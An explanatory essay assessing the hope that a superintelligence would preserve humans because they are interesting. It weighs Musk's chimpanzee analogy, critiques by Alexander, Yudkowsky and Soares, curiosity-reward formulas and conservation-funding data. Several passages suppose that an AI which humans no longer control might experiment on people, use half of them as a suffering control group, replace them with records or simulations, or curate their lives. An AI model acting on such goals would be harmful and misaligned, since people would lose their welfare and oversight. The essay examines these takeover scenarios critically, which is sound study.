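# Would being interesting to a powerful agent secure human welfare?

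## The hope that a superintelligence would keep humans because they are interesting

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some people who expect one to exist doubt that humans could control it, so they look for a reason it would let humans live. One proposed reason is that it would find humans interesting. On this view, a mind that wanted to understand the universe would rather watch human civilisation develop than destroy it.

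The best-known proponent of this hope is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He often supports it by comparing humans to chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but have set land aside for instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on neural networks, held a similar hope before xAI existed. Critics doubt that a curious machine would focus its curiosity on humans, and some add that this curiosity might do humans no good.

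### Musk's proposal

Musk made the argument on television in April 2023, when he told the host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He said such a system was unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). In the same interview, he drew a parallel with how humans treat chimpanzees (UnHerd, 2023). People could decide to hunt chimpanzees down, he said, but "we're actually glad that they exist and we aspire to protect their habitat" (as quoted in the newsletter botified).

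In July 2023 the idea became xAI's safety strategy. Musk launched the company in a live audio talk on Twitter, which Shin (2023) described in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

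*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Musk at greater length on why he prefers curiosity to a moral code. "If you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality," Musk said. He also feared that an AI trained towards a moral ideal might flip to pursuing the opposite. He presented curiosity as the best thing he could come up with. On the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis in January 2026, he listed it with two other values, saying that truth would keep AI from going insane, curiosity would "foster any form of sentience", and a sense of beauty would make for a great future.

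### The conversation of February 2026

Musk gave his fullest defence in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not follow people to Mars. Musk answered that what mattered was for consciousness and intelligence to continue, ideally with humans included. He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans would at some point account for less than 1% of all intelligence. He found it hard to imagine humans being in charge then.

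He said it was still possible to give AI the right values, and he tried to derive those values from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. A mind must exist and be curious to understand anything, he argued, so an AI with this mission would want the universe to contain more intelligence, of more kinds, for longer. It would also want humanity to continue, because "one thing you try to understand is where will humanity go?"

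Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans look like three separate aims. He pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that "we actually have made protected zones for chimpanzees", and that people could have exterminated them but had chosen not to. Patel then asked whether that was the best case for humans once machines had overtaken them.

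Musk did not accept that the reserve was the best case, but he did not explain why things would go better. He said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, that he would encourage Grok, xAI's chatbot, to care about this, and that Iain Banks's Culture novels came closest to describing a good outcome. An AI that cares about expanding human civilisation as well as being curious has a reason to do more than keep humans in a reserve. But Musk had set out to show that curiosity alone would be enough, and this reason depends on a second value.

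Patel raised the same problem in another way. He said that Soviet and Nazi physicists had been rigorous about physics, yet no one should want to give them power, and he asked why an AI good at finding truths would care about human consciousness. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities. He repeated that Mars, with its rocks, was boring compared with Earth, and that a future in which humanity grew would be more interesting than one without humans. Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting arrangement of their atoms, given what else an AI could make from them. Musk answered that variety matters as well as scale, so a few more identical robots would be a poor replacement for humanity.

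Musk, the leading advocate of this hope, also has a substantial fear that it will fail. When he said again that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, Patel summed up his position as "It just keeps us around because we're interesting." Musk did not reject this summary, and said that he was trying to be realistic. According to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, and did not dispute the figure when the interviewer asked whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

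### The same comparison as a warning

Musk once used the apes to make the opposite point. In the 2018 television interview that Axios reported in *Elon Musk*, he said that humans had become more intelligent than other primates and had then crowded them into "a very small habitat". He said that the few remaining gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees lived in zoos, or in jungles so narrowly bounded that they were "sort of like big cages", and he called this "one possible outcome for us". His remedy at the time was to join human brains to computers, the long-term aim of his company Neuralink.

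In 2018 he warned about how much land the apes had lost, and from 2023 he offered the reassurance that people protect what is left. No discovery about apes came between the two, and both descriptions can be true of the same forest. When chimpanzees live in reserves, the species survives, but humans set the boundaries.

Musk gave a third reading of the comparison in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. He said a super-AI might have little interest in ruling humans, just as people do not usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees, according to 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In the fuller account, 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, he says the AI would probably not care about humans at all. But in the same interview he said that a curious AI would want to protect humans to see what they become.

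Indifference and interest are different grounds for survival. An indifferent AI leaves humans alone as long as they are not in its way, but a logging company with no feelings about chimpanzees may still fell their trees. An interested AI has some reason to prevent such destruction, but also a reason to study humans closely and perhaps interfere with them. The comparison with apes cannot support both grounds at once without some account of which attitude the machine would have.

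Schmidhuber expected AIs to be very interested in humans only at first. In *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, a 2017 interview in The Hindu, he said this interest would last for as long as AIs did not understand life and civilisation. Later they would be much more interested in other AIs, and would move into space, where there is far more sunlight, and have little to do with humans. He expected people to survive for the same reason frogs do, because being smarter than frogs does not make anyone want to exterminate them. In the same answer, he acknowledged that humans have accidentally wiped out many species. In his account, human safety after the early period therefore depends on distance and a lack of competition.

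A related argument is that keeping humans would benefit the superintelligence. *epistle to the successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates a 2023 text by James D. Miller, Olle Häggström and others that is addressed to future AIs and argues that preserving humanity would serve their interests. The writers hope the text will be included in training data. Musk sometimes makes a similar argument. In a podcast that 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), he called humans a safety net for civilisation because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. A backup is worth keeping even if it is dull, so this argument could succeed where the argument that humans are interesting fails.

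### The argument in four premises

Musk has never set the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. The superintelligence values what is interesting.
2. Humans rank high among the interesting things it could have.
3. If it finds humans interesting, it will preserve them.
4. If it preserves them, they will live well and run their own lives.

If all four hold, humanity has little to fear from losing control. But each can fail separately, and the objections to them differ in kind.

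Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence would most likely kill everyone, dispute the first premise in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* on their website, If Anyone Builds It. They write that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and that a superintelligence could likewise form and check hypotheses without anything like fascination. Musk can reply that he means to put the value in deliberately, but it is unclear whether anyone knows how. Alexander points out that training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and that many different motives produce such behaviour. An AI might turn out to be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid humans to have children because new people would complicate what it is studying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an actual failure in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.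 After xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". This shows a developer failing to get the value it asked for, but it is weak evidence about later training methods because the chatbot was following a written instruction.

The second premise compares humans with alternatives, so its strength depends on which alternatives are considered. Musk usually compares humanity with rocks or a small number of extra robots, and humans compare well with both. But a superintelligence could choose from everything it is able to build. The premise is also hard to reconcile with Musk's own guess about why aliens have not visited Earth. In the podcast that 凤凰网 covered, he suggested that they may find human civilisation too primitive to be worth contacting, like people in a boat who pass an island of chimpanzees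 and move on because there is nothing to talk about.

The word "preserve" in the third premise can mean several things. Musk told Patel that eliminating humanity would lose the information associated with it, but an agent that wants information may be satisfied with a record. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that stores human brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, and Alexander imagines one that scans everybody and then disposes of the originals. Nobody would go on living an ordinary human life in either case.

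### Interest, concern and three outcomes

Proponents defend the fourth premise least, and it depends on a distinction between interest and concern. *Interest* is an agent's tendency to give attention or resources to something because it is novel, informative or appealing. *Concern* is wanting another being's life to go well for that being's own sake. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together in people. A naturalist who spends years watching a troop of chimpanzees often comes to care what happens to them, but a researcher who infects a chimpanzee to study a disease may be just as interested without caring about its welfare.

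A powerful agent's interest in humans conflicts with their welfare when the most informative treatment is a harmful one. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He also recalls that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but once they learned what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

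Musk's chimpanzee example does not separate curiosity from other motives. People who are glad that chimpanzees exist may be curious about them, feel sympathy for them, or think it wrong to destroy a species. If reserves exist mainly because of sympathy or moral conviction, they are weak evidence of how a merely curious machine would behave. Chimpanzees are also a *charismatic species*, one that attracts unusually strong public interest and sympathy. The hope that a superintelligence would keep humans assumes that it would find them unusually interesting and would also feel sympathy for them.

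The fourth premise also joins welfare and autonomy, which can occur separately. *Welfare* is how well an individual's life goes for that individual, including health, suffering and enjoyment. *Autonomy* is the power of an individual or a community to direct its own life. Survival guarantees neither. Musk's plan reminded Shin of the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. A prisoner in a comfortable house with excellent doctors may have good health and many pleasures but still be unable to leave, while a poor community that governs itself has autonomy even if its members fare badly.

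*Curation* means keeping beings alive while the keeper decides their number, surroundings, breeding or way of life. Curated beings can fare well, and a conscientious keeper may work hard to ensure that they do. But a keeper who values humans for being interesting has a further reason to intervene, because the arrangement humans like may not be the most interesting one to watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) whether humans would be having a good time if an AI optimised humanity to be as interesting to it as possible.

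Musk forecasts that humans will not control AI, but they could still have autonomy. A small country can make its own laws without controlling a large neighbour, but only if the neighbour doesn't interfere. An AI motivated only by curiosity would have no reason to hold back when interfering would teach it more.

### What the evidence can test

No one can observe a superintelligence keeping humans, so any test has to be indirect. Mathematical theories of curiosity and experiments with software agents trained to seek novelty show what such agents pursue and how long one object holds their attention. This evidence bears on the second and third premises, but on the first only to the extent that it shows what curiosity is like when it is programmed.

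Conservation provides evidence about the third premise, with humans as the powerful agent. Funding data show how far interest in a species turns into money and which species receive none, and population records show whether the animals then survive. Studies of captive animals test the fourth premise by measuring health, behaviour and sometimes how much choice an animal has. The histories of collecting, laboratory research and exhibitions of human beings include cases in which people were strongly interested in their subjects but had little or no concern for them. One clear case of this kind refutes the claim that interest always brings good treatment, but a collection of them cannot show how often it does. All of this evidence involves human keepers, who have human sympathies and are subject to human laws, and a machine might have no such sympathies or legal constraints.

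## What an agent that seeks novelty would do with humans

Computer scientists have been writing formulas for curiosity since 1990 and training programs to maximise them. These formulas have no term for kindness, so the programs can show what curiosity does without human sympathy.

Novelty-seeking agents are usually built with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most rewards come from outside the program, like the points in a game, but a *novelty reward* comes from the program itself and rises when the program meets or learns something new. Designers usually add the two together so that the program keeps exploring when points are scarce. A purely curious agent has only the novelty reward.

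### Three formulas for curiosity

Every version needs a world model, the part of the program that predicts what it will observe next. The oldest formula pays the agent for predicting badly. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, traces it to his own work of 1990. If the model predicts the state ŝ and the state s arrives, the reward is the distance between them:

r = ‖ŝ − s‖

A closely related measure, *surprisal*, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what then happened. An event assigned a probability of one half earns 0.69, and one assigned a probability of one in a thousand earns 6.9. Both versions reward the agent whether or not it learns anything from its mistake.

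*Information gain* compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Suppose the agent is unsure of some quantity θ, such as the share of days on which a certain person drinks tea rather than coffee. It starts with a probability distribution p(θ), and after seeing data D it holds a revised one, p(θ | D). Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

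IG = ∫ p(θ | D) ln [ p(θ | D) / p(θ) ] dθ

This is zero if the data leave the agent's beliefs as they were, and it grows as they shift further.

*Learning progress* is how much the model improves after an observation, as distinct from how surprising the observation was. The agent measures its prediction error, updates the model, measures the error again on the same observation, and takes the difference:

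r = error before the update − error after it

Schmidhuber's best-known version counts bits instead of errors. The agent stores its whole history h and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that program p needs, the reward for finding a better program is

r = C(old program, h) − C(new program, h)

Schmidhuber equates a thing's beauty with how briefly the observer can describe it, and its interestingness with how fast that description is getting shorter, which he calls compression progress. Newton's law of gravity is a large example, because one short rule replaces long records of falling objects. A beautiful thing therefore stops being interesting once the observer has fully absorbed its pattern.

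The formulas agree about some things and disagree sharply about others:

| What the agent watches | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | Soon none | Soon none | Soon none |
| A screen of white noise | High for ever | None once the agent knows that it is noise | None on average |
| A new song with a learnable pattern | High, then falling | High, then falling | High while the agent is learning |
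| A person whom the agent predicts as well as it ever will | As much as the person still surprises it | Close to none | Close to none |

The last row matters most for humans. People would probably remain somewhat unpredictable even to a very good observer, but only the first formula assigns any value to that. An agent using that formula would prefer a random-number generator to a person, because the generator is less predictable and takes fewer resources to maintain.

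### How quickly interest fades

The tea drinker shows how fast the reward falls. Assume that each day's choice is independent and that θ never changes. After n days the agent's uncertainty about θ has shrunk in proportion to 1/√n, so it has gathered about ½ ln n of information, plus a constant. The nth day therefore adds

½ ln n − ½ ln (n − 1) ≈ 1/(2n)

The unit here is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The tenth day yields about 0.05 nats, the hundredth 0.005 and the thousandth 0.0005. The first thousand days yield roughly 3.5 nats in total, and the next thousand add only 0.35.

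The reward from further observation never quite reaches zero, but an agent that maximises its reward will compare it with the reward from observing other things. The tenth observation of a new process with one unknown parameter is worth a hundred times as much as the thousandth observation of the tea drinker. For this reason, Schmidhuber forecasts that AIs would be fascinated by humans only until they understood life and civilisation.

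People have more than one unknown parameter. With k parameters and n observations, where n is much larger than k, each further observation yields about k/(2n) nats, so a complicated subject stays interesting for longer. How much longer depends on how fast the agent can observe. Suppose a model of humanity had a trillion parameters, and the agent made one independent observation per second of each of eight billion people. After a day, each further observation would yield less than 0.001 nats.

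The calculation fails if the subject keeps changing. If the tea drinker's habits drift, old observations go out of date and the agent has to keep relearning. When only the last hundred days or so are still informative, each new day still yields about 0.005 nats, however long the agent has been watching. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a mathematical analysis of novelty rewards, describes an extreme case in which a television showing an endless series of new images could hold a novelty-seeking agent's attention forever.

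An agent rewarded for learning from change might keep finding humans interesting, because they have children, quarrel, invent things and change their minds. This is the strongest reading of Musk's claim that an AI would want to see where humanity goes. But humans change slowly, and a superintelligence might learn all it could about one generation long before the next grew up. Instead of waiting, it could produce change itself by moving people, dividing them, or altering what they eat and believe. Its reward would give it a reason to do this, even though people might prefer to stay as they were.

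### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction-error formula by training agents in 54 games and simulated environments without any outside reward, including the game score. One version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and another got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

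The researchers also removed the signal that tells an agent a game has ended. Death then became an ordinary event that sent the agent back to the start, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents mostly avoided it because they had seen the start many times and could predict it. If the starting point had been unfamiliar, the same reward would have given them a reason to die. Musk's argument that a universe of rocks would be dull depends on a similar condition, since the agent would spare humans as long as what followed their loss was less interesting.

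The best-known result came from a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agents eventually reached the reward consistently. Even a perfect model cannot predict a random channel, so the prediction error never goes away and the agent always has a reason to keep changing the channel. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or a partial view of the world can cause the same problem even in an environment with no randomness.

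Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten post that humans may be more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than humans, so a curious AI might eventually want to replace people with noise. He suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have some boring object that would attract the agent more than anything else. The television is such an object for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The other two formulas don't reward noise, because nobody can learn anything from it.

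Recent work has therefore moved towards rewarding learning progress. Hou and colleagues took the idea from research showing that people track their own improvement as they explore. Their program trains a second network to estimate what the previous world model's error would have been, and rewards the agent for the difference between that estimate and the current model's error. They proved, for a simple model of noise, that this reward is zero only when the agent has gained no information. In noisy versions of a maze and several Atari games, their agent explored more and scored higher than rival methods. They still describe exploring well amid noise as an open problem.

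In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a network to estimate how much error would remain after the agent's model had learned all it could. They subtract this estimate from the current error and reward the agent only for the difference, which is the error it can still remove. In a small grid world that mixed learnable events with random ones, the agent learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting unfamiliar places.

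These repairs make agents better at exploring, but they weaken the case for keeping humans. An agent of the 1990 type might stay with people for as long as they could surprise it. The newer agents discount whatever they cannot learn to predict, including any lasting unpredictability in people, and lose interest in the rest once they have learned to predict it.

### Borrowing the human sense of interest

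Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *OMNI* that an agent seeking learning progress can also get stuck, because the world is full of things it could learn that nobody would care about. It could rearrange the silverware in slightly new ways forever and make progress each time. The researchers thought no hand-written formula would fix this, because agents tend to find trivial ways to score well on any measure their designers choose. They instead asked a language model to judge what was interesting, since its training text contains so much writing about what interests and bores people.

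The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. It mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 trivial repeats, such as collecting slightly more wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. GPT-3 picked out the boring tasks, and the training program cut the weight of each to a thousandth. Agents trained this way did better than agents guided by learning progress alone.

A machine with a human sense of interest would presumably find humans fascinating, as people do, so this is the most promising design for Musk's purpose. But human interest fades too. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the language model which tasks the agent could already do well, so that the model could suggest something different. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes their later system, which compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to check whether it is still interesting. The machine would also share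 the human taste for watching crimes and disasters.

It is also unclear how well language models have learned this taste. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people and 12 models to rate how interesting competition mathematics problems were. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. This is close to the agreement among people, since the ratings of one half of the group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's. But most models failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings or their reasons for finding a problem interesting.

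A person's difficulty ratings accounted, on average, for 47% of the variation in how interesting that person found the problems, compared with 90% or more for the reasoning models. If the models' interest in people followed the same pattern, which nobody has tested, they would rate humans as less interesting as humans became easier to predict.

Asking a model directly whether something is interesting reveals little. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and people generally agreed about images, but that both called almost every image interesting when asked directly. A yes about humans would not be enough for Musk's argument, which requires humans to rank above other uses of the same resources.

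Choices are better evidence than ratings. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player freely chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, without knowing that a test on all the recipes would follow. People tended to work through the potions and then rehearse what they had learned. Most of the models preferred the easier potions and repeated the same choice more often than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions successfully than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had kept making potions they already knew.

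Training on human writing gave most of the models tested roughly human opinions about what is interesting, but not the human habit of trying everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour. Telling the models to act like a human participant made little difference. The models date from 2025 and their successors may explore more, although Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they ran GPT-5.4 on the version of the game that people had played.

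### Harm, boredom and replacement

Alexander's suggestion that a curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group follows from ordinary experimental design. Suppose an agent has 1,000 people and wants to know how much some hardship changes them. If a people undergo the hardship and b people do not, the variance of the agent's estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is proportional to 1/a + 1/b. With 500 people in each group, the sum is 0.004. With 100 and 900, it is 0.011, almost three times as large. If nobody undergoes the hardship, the agent cannot estimate the effect. An agent that wanted only this information would choose the even split, as researchers often do with laboratory animals.

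The suffering an experiment causes neither raises nor lowers the reward of an agent that seeks only novelty. History already provides a great deal of evidence about famine and war, which limits what the agent could learn by causing more, and it would learn less each time it repeated an experiment, whether cruel or kind. Curiosity does not rule out cruelty, which is enough to refute the claim that curiosity makes an AI safe, but this does not show that a curious AI would be cruel for ever.

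One of Alexander's scenarios does not follow from any of the three formulas, which support Musk on this point. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties it so that there is nothing left to know. This would satisfy an agent that wants to have complete knowledge, but a novelty reward is given for acquiring knowledge, so an empty solar system would provide as little reward as a dark room.

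Alexander is probably right that an agent that seeks novelty could get bored with humans. He writes that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find sentient lizard-people more interesting. They would not have to be more complex than humans, only less studied, because such an agent changes subject as soon as something else offers more novelty for the same resources. He jokes that the AI would end up taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator, but physics experiments really would compete with people for the same atoms.

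An agent that was still curious about humans might not need them alive. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps ones as crude as the city-building game SimCity, which models residents as little more than preferences about traffic. This option fits Schmidhuber's formula. His first rule is to store everything, and the agent earns its reward by finding shorter descriptions of what it has stored. It could continue to earn this reward from an archive of humanity long after humans had died out.

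Living people have one advantage over simulations, which is that the agent can learn from them where its model of people is wrong. A simulation built from that model can only work out what the model already implies, so the agent would need real humans, or copies so exact that they might count as people themselves. But this advantage shrinks as the model improves, and the agent could check its model with a sample of people instead of all eight billion.

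Yudkowsky and Soares describe, on the If Anyone Builds It website, what they call the most plausible story in which humanity lives on after superintelligence is built. The AI keeps records of the people it has killed, and its probes eventually meet distant aliens who have their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an "alien zoo" and do not consider it a happy ending.

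If Anyone Builds It mainly objects that, for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. It applies the same reasoning to an AI that cares about truth above all else, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. If an agent could build any physically possible mind, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best one for its purposes were human. However, humans evolved without a designer and built a civilisation unaided, a history that no manufactured mind shares. An agent interested in how intelligence arises would value that history, though it might want only a record of it.

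Even an agent that found humans more interesting than anything else might be interested in something about them that has little to do with their welfare. Alexander asks what would happen if the most complex thing about people were the way their fingerprints form. The AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats, and feed people sludge because it had nothing to learn from their food culture.

### The argument from variety

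Musk's appeal to variety, in his interview with Patel and Collison, answers these objections better than the comparison with rocks. He added that an AI would gain very few extra robots by eliminating humanity. The underlying principle is that each additional thing of the same kind adds less. An agent learns almost nothing from the billionth robot of one design, so it does better by keeping some of every kind.

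The argument can be put exactly. Suppose that there are a million kinds of thing, that the agent gives each the same weight, and that devoting an amount x of resources to a kind is worth ln x. The agent then maximises

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln x₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀

with a fixed total of resources, R. An extra unit spent on any kind is worth 1/x, so whenever one kind has more than another the agent gains by moving resources to the poorer one. It stops when every kind has the same amount, and humans receive R/1,000,000. They would never receive nothing, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero.

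This answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because humans would keep a share even if other minds were far more interesting. A kind of mind with ten times the human weight would receive ten times as much as humans.

A millionth could be a large or small amount, depending on what the agent has to divide. Musk estimated in the same interview that a millionth of the Sun's energy would support an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's. If the agent had only the Earth's land to divide, a millionth would be about 149 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Liechtenstein.

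The guarantee that humans get a share depends on using ln x, which makes the complete loss of any kind infinitely bad. It disappears if ln x is replaced with ln (1 + x), which makes having none of something worth zero. For example, suppose the agent has 10 units to spend, and humans have a weight of 1 while some other mind has a weight of 20. Even when all 10 units go to the other mind, the marginal value of spending on it is about 1.8, compared with 1 for humans, so humans get nothing. Musk would therefore need an AI that wanted variety very strongly, and he has not explained how anyone would train one.

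The share also depends on how the agent counts kinds. Patel suggested to Musk that the AI could make a million varieties of robot and give them their own star systems, while humans stayed on Earth. If it made a billion varieties and gave each the same weight as humans, the human share would fall to about a billionth. The formula also protects humans as a kind, and a few hundred people might be enough to represent that kind.

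A larger problem is that x measures the resources the agent devotes to humans, which may not benefit them. The agent could spend these resources on cameras, laboratories or fences. Let h stand for how well people live. Since h does not appear in U, the agent has no reason to improve people's lives or to avoid making them miserable. Someone could add a term for h, but then the agent would care about people as well as find them interesting, and that concern, rather than the interest, would protect their welfare.

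A love of variety could even count against human welfare, because it need not be limited to differences between species. Human lives also vary, and some kinds are wretched. An agent that valued each additional example of a kind of life less than the last would want to keep some slavery and some famine, and would regard the abolition of either as a loss of variety.

### Living for an audience

*How To Live In A Simulation*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), supposes that our descendants may run simulations of people like us, perhaps mostly for entertainment, and may switch them off when they get bored. The simulated people would then have reason to be entertaining. "Be funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic, heroic," Hanson advises. Martyrdom might also help, because observers may want to run a compelling story again. If an especially interesting event is happening nearby,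 people might try to prolong it.

His example is a simulated party that exists for one visitor from the future. The other guests have reason to make sure the visitor enjoys the evening and to stop anyone from leaving. If the visitor wanders off into the city, the simulation might erase the guests and create passers-by in their place. Humans under a curious superintelligence would be in a similar position, even if the world is not a simulation. Like the guests, they would live only while they held someone's attention, and living in harmony may not be the best way to hold it.

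Musk made a similar suggestion in the interview with Patel and Collison, apparently half in jest. If the world is a simulation, he said, the most interesting outcome is the most likely one, because "simulations that are not interesting will be terminated". Earlier in the interview, he had said that being interesting was a reason to expect humanity to grow and prosper.

Hanson reasons from human taste in stories, which a machine may not share. He also allows that the observers might reward praiseworthy lives, but to do that they would need moral views as well as curiosity. The formulas do not favour conflict as such. Learning progress depends on what the agent has yet to learn, and a peaceful society full of inventors could teach it more than another war like the last.

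People who run their own lives do things that a curious keeper would not have thought of, which may be the best reason to hope that it would leave them free. But their freedom would last only as long as the keeper learned more from it than from interfering, and the obvious way to test that would be to interfere with some people and compare them with the rest.

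## Which species receive money and attention

Conservation researchers can compare how much people spend on each animal species with how popular it is and how close it is to extinction. There is good evidence that popular species get more money, but much less evidence that the money saves them.

Most of the research relies on the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species by extinction risk. The lowest-risk grade is "least concern", followed by "near threatened". Species graded "vulnerable", "endangered" or "critically endangered" count as threatened.

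### A few species get most of the money

Guénard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, examined 14,566 conservation projects funded by 37 governments and non-governmental organisations from 1992 to 2016. Almost 94% of threatened species received nothing, while 29% of the money went to species of least concern. According to *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), the University of Hong Kong's press release about the study, 87% of the money for reptiles went to the seven species of marine turtle, although more than a thousand species of lizard and snake are at risk of extinction.

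The press release gives the total as $1.93 billion. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (Lee, 2025), a summary from the researchers' department, reproduces a caption from the paper that equates $73 million with 3.7% of the funding, which implies a total of about $1.97 billion. Both totals work out to roughly $80 million a year, or about 0.3% of NASA's annual budget. According to *The bias in saving nature* (Butler, 2025), the study estimates that reducing extinction risks would cost about $4 billion a year, some 50 times as much.

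The money is also very concentrated. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many*, another summary of the study, reports that 47 species received nearly 40% of the money for single-species projects. Those projects received 53% of all funding, so the 47 species received about a fifth of the total.

Donors favour mammals, but a follow-up article, *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* (Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues, 2025), reports that 92% of mammal species received no funding. Primates, carnivores, elephants, rhinoceroses, and whales and dolphins took 86% of the money for mammals, although they include only about a third of threatened mammal species. Elephants alone received more than $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined. Amphibians got 2.5% of recent funding and their share is falling, yet 41% of them are at risk of extinction, according to *Exploring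 gaps, biases, and research priorities in the evidence for reptile conservation*.

Musk's example, the chimpanzee, is a primate and so belongs to one of the favoured groups. Freshwater snails and their relatives make up 30% of recently documented extinctions, but hardly anyone pays to save them. If a superintelligence found humans about as interesting as people find snails, the record of conservation would give no reason to expect it to protect humans.

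The dataset covers only documented projects that large funders aimed at particular species, so it misses many local efforts and much of the work that protects whole habitats. A frog species that lives in a national park, for example, may benefit from the park even if no project targets it. The elephant figure also excludes private foundations and specialised charities.

Counts that include more kinds of protection are less bleak. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* reports at least one documented conservation action for 58.7% of threatened species in animal groups that the IUCN has fully assessed. An action on record may still be too small to help. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* reports that conservation work was notably insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species, though it could not tell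 real neglect from missing records. The 94% of threatened species without a project of their own from a large funder therefore include some that are protected in other ways.

### Popularity predicts attention better than danger does

Guénard and colleagues described where the money went but did not measure popularity. Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030*, for 835 animal projects that the European Union paid for between 1992 and 2018 through LIFE, its main environmental fund. Vertebrates received about €970 million and invertebrates €150 million. Europe has far more invertebrate species, so the average vertebrate species received 468 times as much as the average invertebrate species.

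The researchers then counted how many projects each species had received, and tested whether extinction risk, body size or popularity best accounted for the number. They measured popularity by how often people searched for the species on Google between 2010 and 2019. Their method was regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Related species tend to resemble one another, so the model also allowed for each animal's class, order and family. Without that adjustment, it has roughly this form:

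ln (expected number of projects) = a + 0.19 × ln (popularity) + effects of body size and extinction risk

Because of the logarithms, popularity multiplies the number of projects rather than adding to it. If two species are alike in size and risk but people search for one twice as often, the model predicts 14% more projects for that species (2^0.19 ≈ 1.14), assuming the logarithms are natural. It predicts about 55% more projects for a species with ten times the searches, and 3.7 times as many for one with a thousand times the searches.

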